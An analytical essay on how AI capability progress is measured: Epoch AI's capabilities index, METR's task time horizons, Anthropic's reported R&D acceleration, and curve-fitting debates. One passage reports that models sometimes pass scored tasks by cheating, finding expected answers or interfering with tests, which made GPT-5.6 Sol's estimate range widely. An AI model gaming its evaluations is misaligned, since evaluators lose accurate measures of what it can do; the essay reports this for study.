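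Sharper benchmarks would bend the line only if the fit mismeasured their slopes, because the slope corrects for sharpness. Suppose the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a new benchmark rises by 3. That is a gain of 3 units of capability if the benchmark's slope is 1, but only 1.5 units if it is 2, so a fit that underestimates the slope exaggerates progress. Slopes are hard to measure because comparing old and new benchmarks requires models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both, and few do. The fit also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve, which Lewis considers doubtful.

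His explanation fits Epoch AI's comparisons fairly well. WeirdML has a relatively small slope and didn't bend. The mathematics index seems to bend less than the full one, and most of its benchmarks are newer and separate models more sharply. Lewis thinks METR's measure has the same weakness, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. If so, METR's result doesn't independently confirm the bend in the ECI. He says his evidence is far from conclusive.

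Both explanations may be partly right. Reasoning models probably did speed up progress in mathematics and coding, and an index that gained many mathematics and coding benchmarks at the same time would make this look like faster progress in general. Researchers could test for a general acceleration by giving models from before and after 2024 the same wide range of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to avoid scores near 0% or 100%. Until then, a general acceleration is only a plausible interpretation of the index's faster rise after 2024.

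### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A newer claim of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up the development of further AI from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the blog thezvi, the staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

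METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable.

Including unreleased models affects this result. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models in its data. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

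METR's judgement is more cautious than the statistical estimate. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. They add that progress on "messy" tasks may be slower. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. However, further automation of research could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

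### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Its staff guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, but they consider this number very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add together and progress doubled in speed, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the use of AI in research.

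In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

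Rising inputs are another possible explanation. METR had expected a large acceleration to require a marked increase in inputs other than training compute, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. One such input could be more researchers, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as a possible cause. Another could be compute for experiments, which METR's finding about training runs doesn't rule out. Epoch AI's estimates show that Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown quickly. A company that hires more people, runs more experiments and gives everyone better AI tools in the same year can't easily tell which of these changes sped up its progress.

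OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the prediction error of the company's models on text and code kept out of training. The error fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a recent model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress on this measure sped up sharply in 2026, and that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. The measure doesn't use benchmarks, so new ones can't have caused the acceleration. However, it concerns a different company from METR's, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation either.

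The public can't check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Xataka, the missing material includes estimates of the acceleration in training, forecasts for future models and a breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. That breakdown would be the most useful evidence for choosing between AI assistance and rising inputs as explanations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

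Outside access changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the estimate was.

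The public index gives only weak support for a similar acceleration across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen about 16 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 14 or 15 points a year in estimates covering longer periods, so the increase in pace is far short of a doubling. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because Epoch AI follows the best released model from any company, whereas METR followed one company's models, including unreleased ones. A company that started behind the leaders would also improve faster than the frontier while it caught up.

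### What a steady slope means

A straight line on the ECI implies a kind of doubling. According to the logistic equation, a gain of r units multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(αr), where α is the benchmark's slope. At 0.69 units a year, the odds on a benchmark with a slope of 1 double every year. At the rate before April 2024, they doubled every two years, which happens to be the pace of Moore's law. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, both doubling times are half as long. Because the doubling time depends on the benchmark's slope, none of these is the doubling time of capability.

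The steady slope is most useful for short forecasts. If it continues, next year's best model should score about 15 points higher than this year's, and the equation converts that gap into expected scores on any benchmark already in the index. The forecast is less reliable for other kinds of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in practice.

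The straight line is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Lewis replaced each model's score with its rank and found that the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores. Ranks don't measure the size of a gain, and they rise faster whenever companies release models more often. An index so similar to a ranking can't show that capability improved by the same amount each year. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's task lengths, so a linear rise in the scores corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

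## How regular is the doubling in the length of tasks AI can do?

Task length has a true zero, unlike scores on the ECI, so it can double in the ordinary sense. The task length at which AI systems succeed half the time, which METR calls the time horizon, has doubled about eight times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, depending on which years and tasks they include.

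### Timing people and scoring models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which originally used a suite of 170 tasks. One group of 97 comes mostly from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are research engineering problems from RE-Bench, with a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66 are single steps of one to 30 seconds, which Kwa and colleagues added to measure models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is "run.sh". A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

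Professionals with an average of about five years of experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, taking 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. This excludes many attempts, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for the lengths of 21 tasks.

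That leaves three or four successful timings for a typical longer task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of people "exceedingly small" and biased. This is a serious objection to any single horizon but a weaker one to the trend, because if every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix problems in METR's code, so the choice of people clearly affects the length of the horizons.

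The doubling time changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. This may have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose human times are estimates. On that benchmark, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect the estimates are too short for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the differences in task length and make progress look faster.

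Each AI model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. The model attempts each task about eight times, and software scores each attempt. Some tasks have a graded score, which METR converts into success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

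### From success rates to a horizon

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function from the ECI. The fit determines h, the time horizon, and β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The equation resembles item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from human times and not from the models' own results. Human time is a fairly good guide to difficulty, since a regression on its logarithm explained 83% of the variation in the average success rate.

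The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points that determine the whole success curve for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings longer. Over those 3.4 doublings, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which is a drop of about a third each time the task length doubles.

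| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18 | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.74 | 43% |
| 24 hours | 0.39 | 28% |

The curve of success rate against task length is very flat near the 50% mark, where doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points. An error that raised the curve by ten points there would therefore roughly double the estimated horizon.

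A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people over four hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes Claude Mythos Preview as having completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, which a model with a much shorter horizon could also do. METR made the stronger claim that the model would succeed on about half of such tasks.

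Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the choice of a 50% success rate made little difference to the trend. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. But the two horizons can grow at different rates for a while. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as for older models.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

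METR has changed both its tasks and its calculations since then. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This raised Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 minutes to 320. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figures below for GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 are rounded values from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), so GPT-4's small rise is due only to rounding.

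| Model | Release | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 12 hours |
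| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in about three years, a 274-fold increase, or 8.1 doublings. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* also counts eight, and calls the gains "startlingly regular". Counting from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, gives nearly 15 doublings, but almost seven of those came before GPT-4 and depend largely on the single-step questions. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between these questions and the longer tasks, so the two parts of the scale don't join smoothly.

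The models got better at more than one thing. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that much of the more recent advance comes from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, not from larger models. METR's horizon can't separate these causes, because it measures a model together with its scaffold.

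### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR wrote of these results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

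The flat curve magnifies the error that comes from having few long tasks. With 14 tasks of eight hours or more, solving one more raises the success rate on them by seven percentage points, and a rise of ten points across the curve doubles the measured time horizon. With 31 such tasks, solving one more adds three points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new results, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

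Marcus objects that the model had reached the limit of the test only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about the 80% level. A 95% horizon would be more useful to anyone who wants to rely on these systems, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure one with confidence. If just one task in 20 were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 95%.

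Cheating is harder to deal with than noise. Because a program scores the tasks, a model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answers or interfering with the test. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

An example shows how the range can get so wide. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR drops those runs. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, the difference between 40% and 70% is about three doublings. Counting cheating as failure probably underrates the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success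 gives the model credit for work it didn't do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between these two ways of counting was at least 4.6 doublings, and METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR had known for some time that it needed a harder test. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to add much longer ones. But a METR staff member predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, that colleagues might struggle to build similar software tasks that could measure the models' true horizons through the end of the year. AI agents had already done some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. Their results were imperfect but better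 than the measured horizons suggested.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review reported the same day that METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, on which models do less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises that report, some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

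*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 2.5 times the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, or about 1.3 doublings. Astra was released five to six months after METR tested Mythos, so the doubling time is about four months, which fits the reported rate. This check is rough because the two task lengths come from different test suites and the 16-hour figure is a lower bound.

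Longer tasks remove the ceiling but make the human times less certain. Timing three people on a task of four working weeks takes 480 hours, nearly a fifth of all the human time behind the original suite, so estimates are hard to avoid for very long tasks. People may misjudge long projects more than short ones. If estimates were correct for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for 40-hour tasks, a model that really went from one hour to 40 would appear to have gone from one to 80. That would add one doubling to the true 5.3 and make the doubling time look 16% shorter, so a true doubling time of 4.3 months would be measured as 3.6.

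### A doubling time that depends on the window

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates. The estimates vary widely depending on the line's starting date.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | original, 170 tasks | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4× |
| 2019–2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6× |
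| since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |
| update of November 2026 | TH2 | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10× |

The three estimates from Time Horizon 1.1 date from January 2026, before METR corrected its model. The correction affects the trend less than it affects the estimates for individual models. With a doubling time of 89 days, a trend line doubles about 8.2 times between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. Lowering the trend line's final value by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

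Kwa and colleagues are more confident about the slope of the trend than about any one model's horizon, because using the same tasks produces the same errors in every model's estimate. If the four-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model that can do them. This argument is strongest for the long series from 2019. Over a shorter window, the slope depends on a handful of models, and METR's measurements are least reliable for the newest of them.

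Estimates of the doubling time over short periods have varied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found 143 days using models from 2024. These figures all come from the original task suite. METR later used the larger suite to calculate a much shorter doubling time of 89 days for 2024 onwards.

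The acceleration is probably real. In Lee's figures, the horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. It then reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6 only 14 months later, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of its interval, it doubled every 4.8 months in the second period. The acceleration may be even greater when measured by task difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the first period covers most of that range.

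The choice of window matters a great deal for planning. With a doubling time of 207 days, tasks would become about 12 times as long in two years, and with 89 days, nearly 300 times as long. Unlike Moore's rate after 1975, METR's has not settled. The newest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is longer than the one from January, but because TH2 has different tasks, this doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed during 2026.

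Task length has doubled eight times since GPT-4, which puts the trend at about the stage Moore's trend had reached in 1965, ten years before he revised its rate. The growth has clearly been some kind of exponential, but nobody has yet seen it hold one rate long enough to plan around.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data fit a levelling-off equally well. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

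h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens. Ge and colleagues write that METR had also considered an S-curve but placed the inflection point far in the future. In Ge and colleagues' own fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

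Their curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the two curves minimise different errors. Theirs minimises the error in minutes, while METR's minimises the error in the logarithm. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60 but by only about two minutes, which would be a very small error for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes. Measuring the error in minutes therefore makes the curve's shape depend mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on the early ones. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two.

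Newer models have since shown that this particular S-curve is wrong. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizon METR had measured around the inflection date was o3's 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be close to four hours. Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same task suite. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is above four. Ge and colleagues had presented the curve as evidence that forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

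Their second model is more interesting because it offers a mechanism. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the ability to reason at length before answering, each following its own S-curve. When one technology matures, the rapid early growth of the next can keep the horizon rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first inflection point, ever more slowly until the last one, and then levels off. Exponential growth would therefore continue only if new breakthroughs kept coming.

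Moore's law was somewhat similar, because several kinds of improvement contributed to the early growth in components per chip. The difference is that Moore could say in advance which kind was running out.

Ge and colleagues date the inflection points to November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so under this model the horizon could grow less than fourfold after June 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would exceed that limit in early 2027. METR's November update is too early to rule out the model, but a few more doublings would rule it out unless a third technology also contributed.

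In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data with item response theory, the statistician Jonas Moss found that steady exponential growth, faster than exponential growth and growth that eventually levels off all fit about equally well, though they lead to very different forecasts. METR itself reports steady exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the trend may change. The curves differ most for the newest models, where one confidence interval can cover nearly four doublings. More measurements of older models won't help to choose between the curves. For that, METR would need longer tasks with reliable human completion times and scoring that models can't cheat.

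## Does doubling the task length mean doubling the capability?

Doubling the task length need not mean doubling the capability. O'Neill and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in a paper mainly about the risks of developing AI in a growth-oriented economy. They fitted an exponential to METR's 2019–2025 estimates of the task length AI systems can complete with 80% success. They found a doubling time of about seven months and concluded that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. If the trend continues, they expect the AI of 2030 to be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They also say it is not yet clear whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

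The arithmetic is correct. Growth of 5,000-fold takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But this growth is in the length of software tasks. GPT-4's horizon at 50% success was about four minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter, so GPT-4's would be about 40 to 60 seconds. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 56 to 83 hours, or about one and a half to two working weeks. A system that finished a two-week software job four times out of five would be extremely useful, but it's not obvious that it would be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4.

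The same paper also cites a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. By that measure GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, whereas the figures for 2030 imply that it is 25 times as capable.

METR describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace. People also misread it as the time the system can work on its own, but a model with a horizon of eight hours may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

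### How human time converts into difficulty

If every doubling of human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount, then every doubling of the horizon would at least represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each task from the systems' successes and failures:

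log-odds of success = α − βθ

Here α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is the same for all systems. They then related difficulty to human time with a curve that can bend but never fall. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For example, a model that completes 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks has a horizon of 3 minutes. A model that completes 54% and 50% has a horizon of 30 minutes, ten times as long, but it completes only four more tasks in every hundred.

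Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. On average, their predictions were more accurate than those from a straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The flat stretch therefore changes the interpretation of growth in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes the latest horizons. But other flat or steep stretches could appear among tasks longer than 30 hours, which this suite doesn't contain. A small improvement in a system would raise its horizon a lot on a flat stretch, while even a large one would barely raise it on a steep stretch.

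Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their ability estimates. After rescaling, the abilities reproduced METR's values almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their own corrected horizons were a visibly worse match. Their explanation is that a system's estimated ability depends on its results across all the tasks, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. METR intended to measure task length, but it may have measured ability on its tasks rather well.

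This supports METR's chart as a record of progress, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its exponential trend. It doesn't support the claim that ability doubles, because of how they did the rescaling:

horizon in minutes = 2^(u + vα)

where u and v are constants. Ability is in the exponent, so the horizon doubles every time ability rises by the same fixed amount.

### Six percentage points per doubling

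Gregory Lewis reached a similar result without a statistical model of difficulty. He compared each AI model's METR horizon with the share of METR's tasks it completes, and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with that share. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

The range of task lengths accounts for this figure quite well. METR's tasks take people between about one second and 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over the doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that masters the next 6% would then have doubled its horizon. (The tasks are not spread quite evenly, and Lewis finds a small bend in the line where the shortest ones end.)

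A better model can get a shorter time horizon because of a flaw in the fitted curve. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 completed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about a quarter. Perfect results on short tasks make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

None of this makes the exponential growth an illusion. METR timed people independently of the AI results, and its tasks could have turned out to have no regular relationship between length and difficulty. A model that gains six points really does complete tasks about twice as long. Lewis therefore looks for the source of the exponential in how people work:

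human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A task that is one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long, and a person who is one unit more able needs a tenth of the time. An adult can recall an answer from the multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out. A question from a doctoral mathematics exam might take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but a doctoral student far less time. Psychologists have similarly found that the logarithms of test-takers' completion times roughly follow a bell curve. The relationship also fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers.

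On this view, a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for the kind of people METR timed. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI system's horizon will grow exponentially when its ability rises steadily. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that ability rises steadily, because Lewis's formula uses units of difficulty and ability that make human time grow exponentially with difficulty, and other units would fit the same times. Lewis treats the choice of units as a matter of interpretation.

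His best argument for preferring the logarithm is an example. He gives the horizon as 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later.

| Step | Increase in task length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2 seconds) to Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 13.1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 minutes | 1.3 |

If capability were proportional to task length, a single version update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress. Measured in doublings of task length, the update was about a tenth as large as the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which is far more plausible.

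The horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at the bottom of its confidence interval, about five hours, the update would have added almost nothing. At 80% success, the step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But the point doesn't depend on these two models, because every quantity that doubles eventually grows more in one doubling than in its whole past. O'Neill and colleagues mention this property as a reason people underestimate exponential growth. It causes no difficulty for transistor counts, since a new chip can add more transistors than all its predecessors did combined. For capability, it means accepting that Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5 by more than Opus 4.5 differs from a system that can do nothing.

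That is a strong reason to reject a capability scale proportional to the horizon. It is weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale because, as Lewis points out, people perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically, and they may judge differences between AI models the same way.

### A straight line and an exponential for the same models

The steady rise of the ECI is compatible with the exponential growth of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon:

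new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI points / 5)

The following table applies this rule to the models whose scores on both measures appear above, starting from GPT-4's horizon of four minutes.

| Model | ECI | Horizon calculated from the ECI | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 142.3 | 39 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.9 hours | 3 hours |

The rule's estimate is very accurate for o1 and too low for GPT-5, which is reasonable for a rough conversion. At 15 ECI points a year, the rule gives three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is close to METR's recent rates. Nearly the same progress appears as a straight line when plotted in ECI points and as a steepening curve when plotted as task length in hours.

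The 5,000-fold increase that O'Neill and colleagues project for 2030 converts to 61 ECI points, which would raise the best score from GPT-4's 126 to about 187. It would be wrong to call this a 5,000-fold increase in capability, or a 48% increase, because the ECI has no true zero.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, tests the conversion on Anthropic's own version of the index. A straight line fitted to the index and the logarithm of the 50% horizon has an R² above 0.99 and predicts horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos, which is not enough to confirm or refute the second prediction. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that rise steadily with each new model will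 correlate strongly.

Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally "impressive" anywhere on its index, the ECI, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. Converting between ECI scores and time horizons doesn't show which scale represents capability, because the data fit two incompatible readings. If capability is proportional to the horizon, equal ECI gains represent ever larger improvements. If equal ECI gains are equal improvements, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of capability.

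### The half-life of an AI agent

A doubled horizon does have a definite meaning if one knows why models fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Each minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, however much of the task the agent has already done. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

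success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. As with a radioactive atom, h is a half-life, but measured in human working time. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a one-day task can't simply do two of them in a row and count as able to do a two-day task.

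In Ord's model, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate. Failure rate is measured on a ratio scale, so "twice as reliable per hour of work" has an exact meaning. O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-fold increase would mean that the agent fails 5,000 times less often per hour of human work, which is a testable claim.

The same reasoning shows why small gains in accuracy can lengthen the horizon greatly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of equal steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p, without ever correcting a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

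H = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step gives a horizon of 69 steps. Raising the accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles the horizon to 138. For the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, then to 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The horizon grows exponentially while the gains in accuracy get smaller.

Their experiments also show that a task can get longer without getting harder. The models received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and had to look up a series of words and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the best of the openly available models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When reasoning models had to do all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude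 4 Sonnet 432, so GPT-5 could do a task about five times as long, though the arithmetic in it was no harder.

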